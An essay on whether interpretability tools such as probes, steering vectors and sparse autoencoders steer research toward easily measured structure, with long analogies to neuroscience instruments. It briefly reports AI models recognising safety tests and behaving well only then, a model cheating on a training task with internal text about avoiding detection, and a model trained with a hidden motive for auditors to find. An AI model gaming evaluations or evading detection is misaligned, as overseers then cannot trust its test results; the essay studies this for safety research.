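# Whether Available Tools Steer AI Interpretability Toward What Is Easy to Measure

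## The question, and the tools it concerns

Interpretability research studies the inside of an AI model, meaning the numbers it computes on the way from a question to an answer. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the billions of values in a large language model, and nobody has written down what any of them is for. Much of the interest in interpretability comes from safety. A model can behave well in a test because it is safe or because it has recognised the test, and its answers may look the same in both cases.

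Most of this work relies on a few tools. Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders have been standard for several years. Researchers have also developed methods that turn a model's internal numbers into sentences, such as the natural language autoencoder, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in May 2026. The worry is that these tools show some kinds of structure far better than others, that researchers have drifted toward studying what the tools show well, and that this leaves out the processing that matters for safety. Judging whether the worry is justified requires some knowledge of what each tool does.

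### Activations and directions

A language model first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer takes the lists that the previous layer produced and computes new ones:

$$h^{(i)} = \text{Layer}_i\left(h^{(i-1)}\right)$$

The model converts the last layer's list of numbers into a prediction of the next token. An *activation* is the list at one layer for one position in the input. It typically has thousands of entries, and researchers learn very little by reading them one at a time, because a single entry tends to respond to many unrelated concepts.

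So researchers look at directions instead. A list of two numbers describes a point on a map, and also an arrow from the map's origin to that point. A list of four thousand numbers does the same in a space with four thousand dimensions. A *linear feature* is a concept that the model represents as one direction in this space, with the distance along that direction giving the concept's strength. If $d$ is an arrow of length one in that direction, the concept's strength in activation $h$ is the dot product $d \cdot h$, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If "this text is angry" were a linear feature, the activation for a furious sentence would be much further along the direction than the activation for an irritated one. Many concepts seem to work roughly like this. Researchers disagree about whether nearly all of them do, and the answer matters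 because the three older tools all work with directions.

### Probes and steering vectors

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that reads a concept from activations. The researcher collects activations from texts that contain the concept and texts that lack it, labels them 1 and 0, and fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the first group and near 0 for the second. The function $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so $p$ works as a probability. Fitting means minimising the average of $-[c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)]$ over the examples, where $c$ is the label, which punishes confident mistakes heavily. Geometrically, the probe puts a flat boundary through activation space with the concept on one side. If it classifies new examples well, the information is present in a form that a flat boundary can pick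 out. The model may or may not use it.

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to activations, or subtract from them, to change what the model does. The usual recipe takes $N$ activations from examples that show a behaviour and $M$ from examples that do not, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_j^{-}$$

While the model generates text, the researcher replaces $h$ at one layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change.

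Suppose activations had only three entries. Two flattering answers give $(4, 1, 2)$ and $(6, 3, 2)$, with mean $(5, 2, 2)$. Two blunt answers give $(1, 2, 1)$ and $(3, 2, 1)$, with mean $(2, 2, 1)$. The steering vector for flattery is the difference, $(3, 0, 1)$. If the model later computes $(2, 5, 1)$ for a new question, adding the vector at strength 2 gives $(8, 5, 3)$, and subtracting it once gives $(-1, 5, 0)$. The middle entry separates the two groups perfectly, since it is 2 in both blunt answers and 1 or 3 in the flattering ones, but the steering vector has a zero there because the averages are equal.

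The examples need more care with real models. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that were identical except for the final answer letter, so that most of what was unrelated to the behaviour would cancel in the subtraction. One of their vectors was for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea with the vector added and declined to recommend the diet with the vector subtracted. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) still uses the difference of means as the simple and well-supported choice.

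It also fails a good deal. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models toward 150 concepts at many different strengths, using both difference-of-means vectors and the weights of a probe as the direction. Depending on the model and method, between 11% and 23% of attempts produced a coherent answer that contained the concept. Weak pushes tended to leave the concept out, and strong ones wrecked the answer. (Those averages include plenty of badly chosen strengths, so a patient user would do better.)

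*Ablation*, a method related to steering, means removing a component or direction from a model and observing what changes. Both methods test whether what a researcher has found affects the model's behavior, which a probe alone cannot do.

### Sparse autoencoders, and activations put into words

Probes and difference-of-means steering both require examples of a concept, so somebody has to name the concept beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base their defence of the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) on this limitation. They grant that SAEs have lost to simpler methods in large evaluations on known concepts, but argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts the researcher could not have specified.

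An SAE is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. It has two halves. An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of strengths $z$, usually much longer than $x$ and almost all zeros. A decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its strength and adds them up (plus a constant) to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training minimises the loss

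$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each entry of the original and the copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the sizes of all the strengths, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. A widely used variant drops the penalty and instead keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

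The two terms trade off against each other. Suppose an SAE could describe an activation with a single entry of strength 3, leaving a squared error of 1, or describe it perfectly with a dozen entries whose strengths sum to 20. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the short description has a loss of $1 + 0.3 = 1.3$ and the perfect one has a loss of $0 + 2 = 2$, so training favours the short one, which omits part of the activation. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the losses are 1.03 and 0.2, so training favours the perfect one. How much of the activation an SAE captures therefore depends partly on the $\lambda$ its builder chooses.

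The part that a description fails to reproduce, $x - \hat{x}$, is the *residual*. The corresponding score over a whole set of activations is *variance explained*, the share of their variation that the description reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A score of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the variation in the residual. It gives no indication of whether that tenth is noise or something the model depends on.

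To learn what a dictionary entry stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model compare those texts with others and propose a description. Early SAEs on a small model had entries for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Peng and colleagues give the example of a later SAE's entry for the Byzantine Empire, which responds to the topic in English, French and Spanish.

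*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the newest tool, which uses copies of the model under study instead of a dictionary. One copy takes an activation and writes a passage of text about it. A second copy takes only that text and tries to rebuild the activation, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The output is ordinary prose, which is convenient but also a hazard. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the company's summary of the work, warns that the explanations are sometimes false; one described a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the input. False statements about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch than errors of this sort, which anyone can check against the transcript.

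### The streetlight worry

The *streetlight effect* means searching where it is easy to look instead of where what you want is likely to be. The name comes from an old joke about a man who dropped his keys across the road but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better there.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, warn of a streetlight effect in which a whole field concentrates on features that give strong signals and "ignores others that may nevertheless be important in the system's computations". They add that the problem is worse if the features easiest to detect are also the simplest to interpret. Their warning is about neuroscience, though their experiments used artificial networks.

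Inside AI safety the complaint has been blunter. In May 2024, after Anthropic published SAE results on one of its large models, Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, described high-profile interpretability work as "illustrative examples, streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". The objection was to the order of events. Researchers had trained the SAE, browsed what it found and then demonstrated edits using the findings. Casper wanted an experiment that fixed the list of edits first, tried to carry them out with an SAE, and compared the results with those of rival methods. (The same post says that SAE research is not misguided.)

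A participant in an online forum for AI safety researchers made a more sweeping version of the claim, telling newcomers that mainstream alignment work is more tractable than theory but "inevitably streetlighting". Joseph Bloom, who works on interpretability, replied "Half-agree". Bloom thought people in the field could work closer to the hard part of the problem, but that many of those drawn to the field's more legible areas had not engaged with alignment deeply enough to notice where the effect might be occurring.

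These people have different concerns. Lampinen and colleagues start with the strength of signals, Casper with how researchers choose their demonstrations, and the forum participants with the question of which problems people take up at all.

### Three claims that can come apart

The charge that tools steer the field toward what is easy to measure contains three claims:

1. The tools have a *detection bias*: they register some kinds of structure more readily than others that matter as much.
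2. *Topic selection* follows the tools: researchers choose questions partly because the tools at hand deal with them well.
3. What goes neglected as a result matters for safety.

Any of these can be true without the others. A biased tool does little damage if researchers choose their questions for independent reasons and switch methods when one fails. Researchers can also converge on a tool with no particular bias because its code is free and reviewers like the papers. And even if many researchers do converge on a biased tool, everything they overlook could be routine and harmless.

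Testing for detection bias requires networks whose contents the researcher already knows. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs fail to recover the true features in synthetic data, even where reconstruction looks good. This failure alone doesn't show bias, because a tool that missed every kind of feature equally often would be poor but not biased. A better test varies the kind of structure while holding its importance fixed. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned two classifications perfectly, one depending on a simple linear property of the input and the other on a complicated nonlinear one. In the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over half the variance and the complicated one for about 5%. An analysis that treats variance as a measure of importance would wrongly rank the simple property far above the complicated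 one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out, in discussing SAEs, that the true features of real language models are unknown. Evidence of bias in those models therefore has to come from mathematical argument and from what researchers find in the residual.

Whether tools influence which topics researchers choose is a question about people, so the evidence should come from publication records, researchers' own accounts and, best of all, changes in a field's questions when a tool arrives or falls out of favour. The popularity of linear tools proves little by itself, since anyone who believes that most concepts are linear features has a good reason to use them. Some researchers' accounts are awkward for the field. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025,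 the team regrets having measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, a convenient substitute for its goal, when it could not say what a lower but non-zero error meant. However, Peng and colleagues recount that the team had by then announced it would give SAE research lower priority after SAEs performed worse than simple baselines, which looks like a response to evidence, if a slightly late one.

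*Safety-relevant computation*, which the field might be neglecting, is the internal processing that decides whether a model deceives, pursues hidden goals, recognises tests or causes harm. In one case, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's pre-release tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at spotting tests and behaved accordingly. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. In another case, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated on a training task, and natural language autoencoders produced text about how to avoid detection. In a third, artificial case, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a single hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and asked auditors to find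 the motive.

The Sonnet and Mythos cases are weak evidence of how much the tools miss, because much of what anyone knows about the processing inside the model came through one of those tools. Planted motives are better evidence because the researchers know what is there, but they also choose what to plant and may choose the sort of thing their tools can find. The strongest evidence for the claim would be harmful processing that the standard tools missed and that another method, or the model's later behaviour, revealed. Repeated audits in which the standard tools found the harmful processing would count against the claim.

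The Sonnet case shows that what is easy to measure can still matter. A steering vector is a single direction, about the simplest structure a tool can look for, yet subtracting one changed the result of a safety test on a frontier model. Lampinen and colleagues likewise report that the easily found features in their small networks play an important causal role in behaviour, though they do not account for all of it. An auditor can therefore find a hidden motive using a tool with a strong detection bias, provided other methods confirm the finding. If the auditor finds nothing, the bias makes it unclear whether the motive is absent or takes a form the tool detects poorly.

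## What brain recording and imaging tools showed and what they missed

Neuroscientists have worked with biased instruments for most of a century, and they have often found what one instrument missed by later using a different one. They can therefore say fairly precisely what the older instruments missed and why. This is much harder with sparse autoencoders, because the true features are unknown.

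### The microelectrode and the cells that fire often

Neurons signal with *spikes*, pulses of voltage that last about a thousandth of a second. A microelectrode is a fine wire, insulated except at the tip, which a researcher lowers into the brain until it picks up the spikes of a nearby cell. In the classic experiment, the researcher shows an animal a series of pictures and notes which ones make the cell fire. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began working with cats in the late 1950s, found that many cells in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes) respond to a bar or edge at one angle and respond little to other angles. This preference is the cell's *tuning*. It gave researchers something to look for in any neuron they could record.

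The answers for V1 added up to what Bruno Olshausen, in *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, a talk from 2004, called the standard model. Leaving time aside, it looks like this:

$$r = f\left(\frac{\sum_{x,y} K(x,y)\, I(x,y)}{s + \sum_j a_j}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the brightness of the image at each point, and $K$ is the cell's receptive field, a set of weights for the patch of the scene that affects it. The numerator is the dot product of $K$ and $I$, the same operation used to read a linear feature from an activation. The model divides it by the activity $a_j$ of neighbouring cells plus a constant $s$, and a simple curve $f$ converts the result into a firing rate $r$.

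The 85% in the title is a rough estimate of how much of V1 such a model leaves unexplained. Olshausen listed five problems with the accepted view, beginning with biased sampling. An electrode picks up large spikes more easily than small ones, and a researcher can only identify a cell that fires often enough to stand out from the background. Suppose a hundred cells lie within range of the electrode's tip, and ten fire ten times a second while ninety fire once every hundred seconds. In a five-minute recording, each busy cell produces 3,000 spikes and each quiet one produces 3, which is too few to analyze. The researcher reports ten cells with an average rate of ten spikes a second, and nothing in the data reveals that the true average for the hundred is about one.

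When researchers recorded with single electrodes, their search habits made this worse. They would push the electrode deeper until a cell responded to the pictures on hand, so they were unlikely to study cells that did not respond to those pictures.

The next problem on Olshausen's list was biased stimuli. Laboratories used bars, spots and gratings because they could control them precisely, but a cell that looks simple when tested with simple stimuli may respond quite differently to a natural scene. Olshausen also complained of biased theories, of the neglect of context (recording one neuron at a time reveals little about how neurons influence each other) and of "ecological deviance", the gap between the laboratory and what an animal normally looks at. He and David Field expanded the argument a year later in *How close are we to understanding V1?* (2005). Only part of the argument concerns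 the electrode, which does not require researchers to use gratings, although a short recording from one cell does favour stimuli that they can describe with two or three numbers.

Electrodes had passed over many neurons. Estimates from animal recordings and from imaging of individual cells put the share that are silent, or that fire very rarely, at 60% to 90%. Some neuroscientists asked whether the brain had a "dark matter" problem, a phrase from astronomy that invites overstatement. In *Silent Neurons*, a column for *Discover* magazine, Neuroskeptic describes a paper in which Saak Ovsepian argues that the great majority of nerve cells are "permanently silent", and is unconvinced. That scepticism seems right on methodological grounds, because no experiment lasts long enough, or tries enough stimuli, to show that a cell never fires. A neuron that responds only to one uncommon smell would appear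 silent in a laboratory that studies vision. The estimates do support the weaker claim that decades of tuning measurements describe the active minority of neurons much better than they describe the rest.

### Glia, which do not fire at all

Glia make up roughly half of the cells in the brain, but they do not fire spikes, so a researcher who put an electrode into one found only a fairly steady voltage. Textbooks long gave an accurate but incomplete description of glia as support tissue that feeds, insulates and cleans up after neurons.

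Calcium imaging detects changes in calcium, which many kinds of cells use as an internal signal whether or not they spike. The researcher loads cells with a dye that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, then films them through a microscope. In 1990, Cornell-Bell and colleagues used the dye fluo-3 to film astrocytes, a common type of glia, taken from the hippocampus and grown in a dish. They then added glutamate, the main chemical that neurons use to excite one another.

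The dye made it possible to watch calcium inside the astrocytes rise promptly and begin to oscillate. Often the rise travelled as a wave through one cell and into its neighbours. Cornell-Bell and colleagues traced the response to two types of glutamate receptor, one that releases calcium from stores inside the cell and one that lets it in from outside. They suggested that networks of astrocytes might form a long-range signalling system in the brain. Earlier work had found glutamate-sensitive channels on astrocytes and hinted at some such role.

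Charles (1998), in *Intercellular Calcium Waves in Glia*, reviewed reports of these waves in cell cultures, brain slices and intact retinas. Some waves started spontaneously and others followed a stimulus, and their patterns differed between preparations. The retina was the closest of these preparations to a working brain, so the early evidence could not establish what the waves do in a living animal. Imaging calcium as it spreads through astrocytes is also limited because it shows that they respond to a signal and pass something along, but not that any neuron responds.

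The electrode explains only part of the delay. Neuroscientists also had a theory that spikes carry the brain's information, which implied that a cell without spikes carried none. (How much instruments lead a science and how much ideas do is an old dispute.) Electrode recordings fit the theory so well that neither could be used to find a mistake in the other. Finding one required a method sensitive to chemistry.

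### Functional MRI and the direction of the signal

Unlike implanted electrodes, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) doesn't require surgery, so researchers could use it to study healthy people doing arithmetic or remembering their childhoods. It measures blood oxygenation through the blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. Haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen slightly disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, so the signal from a patch of tissue rises when the tissue contains less of this haemoglobin.

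Active neurons use more oxygen, which by itself would lower the signal. The vessels normally respond by sending in more fresh blood than the tissue needs, and the signal goes up. The fraction of oxygen that tissue extracts from the blood passing through it is

$$E = \frac{M}{F \times C}$$

where $M$ is the rate of oxygen use, $F$ is blood flow and $C$ is the amount of oxygen that arterial blood carries. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured these quantities in 40 people. In regions where the BOLD signal rose during a number puzzle, flow increased by 6.5% and oxygen use by 3.1%. Dividing 1.031 by 1.065 gives 0.968, so $E$ fell by about 3%, and the signal rose by 0.37%.

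The sign of the BOLD change depends on whether oxygen use or blood flow increases more. If oxygen use rises by 23% and flow by only 5%, $E$ rises by about 17%, and a standard model of the signal predicts that BOLD will fall by 1.3%. Anyone looking only at the scan would conclude that this part of the cortex had become less active, when it had become more active.

For thirty years, fMRI's limits mattered less than one might expect, because researchers mostly used it to find where in the brain something happens. They scan someone doing a task, scan them again doing a simpler one, and subtract the second scan from the first to map where the signal differs. fMRI does this well, but it is poor at showing what the neurons in those areas are computing. A typical voxel, the smallest cube of tissue in the image, is about three millimetres on each side and holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. If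 half of them fire faster while the others fire more slowly, the changes may cancel out. Blood flow also takes several seconds to respond, and by then a neuron may have fired dozens of spikes and stopped. The brainstem is hard to image because its clusters of neurons are small and it moves with each heartbeat, and many scans have left out the lower part of the cerebellum to save time.

A rise in the BOLD signal was supposed to be a relatively safe sign of increased neural activity, while a fall was always more doubtful. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* (2026) describes good evidence linking falls to inhibition, but also reports of falls during large increases in activity, such as seizures. Yet the default mode network became famous because its signal falls when people turn from daydreaming to a task, which is usually interpreted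 as its neurons doing less.

Epp and colleagues tested that reading with extra scans that estimate oxygen use more directly. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. In their preprint, the mismatch affected 31% of voxels where the signal rose during the puzzle and 66% of those where it fell. Some voxels had a rising signal when people recalled events from their own lives and a falling one when they did the puzzle. In the memory task, blood flow in these voxels rose by 5.94% and oxygen use by 3.54%, consistent with the textbook account. In the puzzle, blood flow fell by 0.47% while oxygen use still rose by 1.68%. Because the tissue was the same in both tasks, a peculiarity of its blood vessels is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

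The 40% figure got a lot of attention but has not held up well. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (2026) reanalysed data from 38 of the 40 participants. Its main criticism is that Epp and colleagues used the sign of the group's typical change in each voxel without testing whether that change differed reliably from zero. Estimates of oxygen use are noisy, and pure noise would disagree with BOLD half the time. An earlier simulation by Huth had shown that moderate noise could produce a mismatch of around 40% even if the two underlying signals agreed perfectly.

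With a test for reliability added, 77.2% of voxels fell out as unclassifiable. Of all the voxels, 17.4% showed agreement and 5.4% showed opposition. That sounds like a rout, but the split between rising and falling signals is more interesting than the total:

| BOLD signal | Oxygen use moved the same way | Oxygen use moved the opposite way | No reliable change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
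| Fell | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

Where the direction of change in oxygen use could be determined, oxygen use nearly always rose when the signal rose. When the signal fell, oxygen use still rose about nine times in ten. The reanalysis therefore supports the usual interpretation of signal increases, but undermines the usual interpretation of decreases more than its title suggests.

Reviewers of the reanalysis pointed out that a voxel with no significant change might have a real change that the study was too small to detect, or no change at all, and that neither case counts as agreement. They also noted that the reanalysis selected its voxels by a different method, which could have lowered the number of mismatches. One reviewer raised the possibility that the blood measurements are consistently wrong in some voxels. A significance test can't rule out an error that occurs in every participant.

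*Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) compared BOLD with glucose consumption, a separate sign that tissue is working. During the harder of two tasks, glucose use rose in the posterior cingulate, a core part of the default mode network, and in the right lateral prefrontal cortex, while the BOLD signal in both places was flat or falling. Glucose and oxygen are not interchangeable, but I would expect a region that had switched off to use less of both.

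### Two instruments on the same tissue

In most of these cases the later instrument was used to study something different from the earlier one, so it is hard to tell whether differences in the results came from the tools or the tissue. Joshua Siegle and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle made a cleaner comparison in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging and electrophysiology* (2021). They used recordings from the visual cortex of awake mice, made under closely matched conditions with the same kinds of pictures. Some mice were recorded with silicon probes, which carry many electrodes, and others with calcium imaging, in which neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell after a spike.

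The two methods gave different results on two basic measurements of the mouse's visual cortex, so they can't both have given a fair picture of it. The probes showed a larger share of neurons responding to the pictures at all. Calcium imaging showed neurons that were more *selective*, meaning that they responded more strongly to their preferred pictures relative to the others. This held for every type of stimulus the researchers compared.

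The protein accounts for a good part of the difference. One or two spikes may produce a glow too faint to detect, while a burst produces a bright one. Take a cell that fires ten spikes for a vertical grating and two for a horizontal one. A simple index of selectivity divides the difference between the two responses by their sum, which gives $8/12$, or 0.67. If the imaging loses the first two spikes of every response, the same cell seems to give 8 and 0, and its index is a perfect 1. Another cell, which fires two spikes for vertical gratings and none for horizontal ones, seems not to respond to anything. (Real indicators are messier than this, with responses that grow unevenly and fade slowly.)

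Siegle and colleagues tested the idea by feeding the spikes from the probes into a model of how spikes become fluorescence, then analysing the simulated films as if they had come from a microscope. This brought the two datasets closer but did not remove every difference. The gap in responsiveness closed only when they limited the comparison to neurons with a minimum level of activity and little sign of contamination. Spikes from a neighbouring cell can contaminate a neuron's record and make that neuron look responsive when the neighbour responds.

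The two methods biased the results in different directions. Electrodes tended to miss quiet cells and sometimes merged the signals of the cells they detected. Calcium imaging could show a quiet cell but missed much of its activity. Researchers had used calcium imaging to correct the electrode-based picture of glia, but here they needed electrodes to correct the imaging-based picture of neurons. A laboratory with only one of the two methods could have published a careful estimate of how selective the visual cortex is that partly reflected its equipment.

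### Recording almost everywhere at once

The choice of where to put the electrode also introduces a large bias. For decades, researchers studying how animals make decisions recorded mostly from areas where they expected to find something. In monkeys, neurons in parts of the parietal and frontal cortex fire faster as evidence for a choice builds up, which makes these areas excellent candidates for where the choice happens. But when other researchers silenced some of these areas, the animals in several experiments chose about as well as before. Other areas had to be involved, and there are hundreds to search.

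The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, recorded from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports 699 probe insertions on a regular grid, which reached 279 brain areas. The mice all did the same task, in which a striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. Some patches were faint and some were invisible. In each block of trials, the patch was four times as likely to appear on one side as on the other, so a mouse could do better than chance by learning which side was more likely. On invisible trials, the mice earned a reward 58.7% of the time.

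The reported total is 621,733 neurons, but many of these are mixtures of several cells that the software could not separate. The stricter test for a single well-isolated neuron was passed by 75,708, or about 108 per probe insertion. That is still far more than earlier researchers could record with a single wire in a cat.

The researchers then asked, for 201 areas with enough good neurons, whether activity there carried information about the picture, the choice and the outcome. They did this in several ways. *Decoding* trains a logistic regression on a region's activity, which makes it a linear probe in all but name. The *single-cell test* looks for individual neurons whose firing changes with one variable while the others stay fixed. The *trajectory* analysis pools neurons from all the mice and measures how far the region's overall activity diverges between, say, left and right choices. The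 number of areas that passed was:

| Analysis | Picture (left or right) | Choice (left or right) | Outcome (reward or not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 40 | 172 | 198 |
| Single-cell test | 19 | 120 | 193 |
| Trajectory | 104 | 115 | 200 |

The choice results are a problem for any account that confines decisions to a few areas. All the activity came from the tenth of a second before the wheel first moved, so feedback from the moving paws cannot explain it. Some of the strongest signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, which many neuroscientists had associated with carrying out movements, while many cortical areas had relatively weak signals. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025) quotes a participant as saying that neuroscience had traditionally "looked at brain regions in isolation".

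The International Brain Laboratory's press release *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (2025) presents the map as a challenge to the hierarchical view of the brain. Angelaki and colleagues go further in one respect, concluding that the data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems supports a given behaviour. I think that is a little stronger than decoding can support. Activity in an area can predict a choice because the area helped to make it, or because another area made it and sent out a copy of the signal. Angelaki and colleagues mention such copies as a possible source of the signals and acknowledge that they cannot determine what each system contributes. Someone could still believe that a few areas make the decision and the rest receive copies of it, but could no longer cite a lack of choice signals in other areas as evidence, since that lack was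 mostly due to researchers not having looked there.

The table also shows how much the result depends on the analysis, since the same recordings yielded 19, 40 or 104 areas with information about the picture. The single-cell test strictly controls for confusion between variables but easily misses a weak signal spread over many neurons. The trajectory method gains statistical power by pooling all the mice, but it cannot show whether an effect appeared in each of them. Decoding does not separate variables that go together. A trained mouse usually chooses the side with the picture, so a region with information only about the choice can appear to have information about the picture too.

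Outcome is the most extreme case. Practically the whole brain seems to respond when a mouse receives a drop of water as a reward, but the mouse also licks. Activity in many areas rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the licking. The researchers suspect that much of the "reward" signal is movement, and their task gave them no way to separate the two.

### Sampling, averaging and the choice of task

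These instruments narrowed what people studied by different routes, and a remedy for one does little for the others.

Researchers usually correct a biased sample by collecting from more places or with less regard for what looks promising. The brain-wide map did this for brain areas by placing probes on a grid, but larger areas still got more probes, and the software had more difficulty where cells lie close together. The grid also gave up an advantage of using one electrode, which let a researcher move a picture around until it fell on the part of the scene that the cell responded to. On the grid the picture stayed in place, and at most about a tenth of neurons in any area responded to which side of the screen it was on, perhaps because many responded to other parts of the screen. The bias is worse when earlier samples determine later ones. Angelaki and colleagues note that researchers typically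 chose regions based on earlier recordings, so they would keep recording from an area that early electrodes had favoured.

Collecting more data of the same kind cannot recover detail that was averaged away during measurement. A thousand more scans at three millimetres would still combine the activity of the neurons in each cube. Researchers can also average data during analysis, which is easier to undo. In one voxel from the fMRI reanalysis, the group average shows BOLD and oxygen use rising together, although they move in opposite directions in 22 of 40 participants, so the average is correct but describes only a minority. In the brain-wide map, the task explained only a limited part of the variation in single neurons' firing, even though most neurons had some relation to it. The rest may reflect fidgeting or processes that are not timed to the task. Averaging trials aligned to the moment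 the picture appears removes any activity that is not timed to the picture.

The choice of task is the hardest of these to notice, because a task that an instrument cannot handle produces no bad data. People in a scanner have to lie still. The extra measurements of Epp and colleagues also needed about six minutes of each activity, compared with 30-second blocks for ordinary BOLD. Six minutes works for mental arithmetic but not for surprise or getting a joke. The International Brain Laboratory wanted results that twelve laboratories could pool, so it trained every mouse on the same task until they performed alike. Angelaki and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to study how differences between animals relate to their brain activity. They also dropped trials on which the mouse first moved the wheel less than 80 milliseconds after the picture appeared, before it could plausibly have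 reacted to it. Their map of the mice's decisions therefore excludes these early movements, which made up 22.8% of first movements.

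## Whether tools set the agenda of neuroscience, and what carries over to AI

Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about how much the field's tools have determined what it studies. Bickle (2016), in *Revolutions in Neuroscience*, argued that revolutions in the field "turn exclusively on the development of new experimental tools". Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, replied that tools had played a minor role.

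### Revolutions that began with a tool

Bickle was arguing against Thomas Kuhn, whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* is still the standard account of how sciences change. In Kuhn's account, a field works within a paradigm (a shared set of concepts and methods) until results that don't fit it accumulate and a rival paradigm replaces it. Bickle thinks this is wrong about the last sixty years of neuroscience. He names four developments that each began with a technique and changed researchers' daily work: recording from single neurons, switching off chosen genes in mammals, imaging the working human brain, and controlling selected neurons with light.

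The gene case is the argument's strongest example. By the late 1980s many neuroscientists suspected that memory depends on long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons after heavy use. Richard Morris had given rats a drug that blocks a receptor needed for LTP. The rats could still swim to a platform marked by a flag, but they were poor at learning the location of a platform hidden under cloudy water. However, blocking the receptor might also have disrupted the circuit in some other way. Researchers knew this and didn't expect more experiments with the same drug to help. Bickle calls a recognised technical obstacle of this kind a tool's *motivating problem*.

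A solution came from developmental genetics, where Mario Capecchi had worked out how to disable a chosen gene in mice. In 1992 Alcino Silva and colleagues disabled the gene for an enzyme that acts one step after the receptor. Ordinary signalling between neurons looked normal, but LTP was badly impaired, and the mice did poorly at finding the hidden platform. Bickle calls the first striking demonstrations of a tool its *hook experiments*. After this one, laboratories across neuroscience soon began disabling genes too.

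Optogenetics followed a similar course. Researchers give neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein from algae, then switch those neurons on or off with light. In a famous 2013 experiment, researchers tagged the neurons that were active while a mouse explored a harmless cage, then reactivated them while the mouse received shocks in a different cage. The mouse later froze in the harmless cage. Bickle reports roughly 100 optogenetics publications in 2010 and nearly 900 in the first half of 2015.

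The word "exclusively" is hard to defend. Silva's group disabled that gene to test an idea about memory that had been in print since 1973. A clean test required the tool, but the group picked that gene and put the mice in water because of the idea. Bickle himself is milder in his closing remarks, where he writes that revolutions have "mostly to do with" new tools.

### Revolutions that did not

Parker keeps Kuhn's definition, under which a revolution has to replace old concepts with incompatible ones. Optogenetics has not done that. Ed Boyden, who helped invent it, wrote in 2015 that it had not led to a major paradigm shift, and that so far it had made "the study of circuits more tractable". Parker adds that someone who left research on long-term potentiation before 1990 could still follow the papers published after gene knock-outs were introduced.

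Parker's own cases are five changes of mind:

- Nerves carry electricity, not a fluid called animal spirits.
- Different areas of the cortex do different jobs.
- Neurons are separate cells.
- Neurons signal to each other with chemicals.
- Adult mammals grow some new neurons.

The second owed most to Franz Joseph Gall, who inferred people's character from bumps on their skulls and was wrong in nearly every detail. On the third, Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain, but Golgi saw one continuous net where Cajal saw separate cells, so the stain alone can't have settled the matter.

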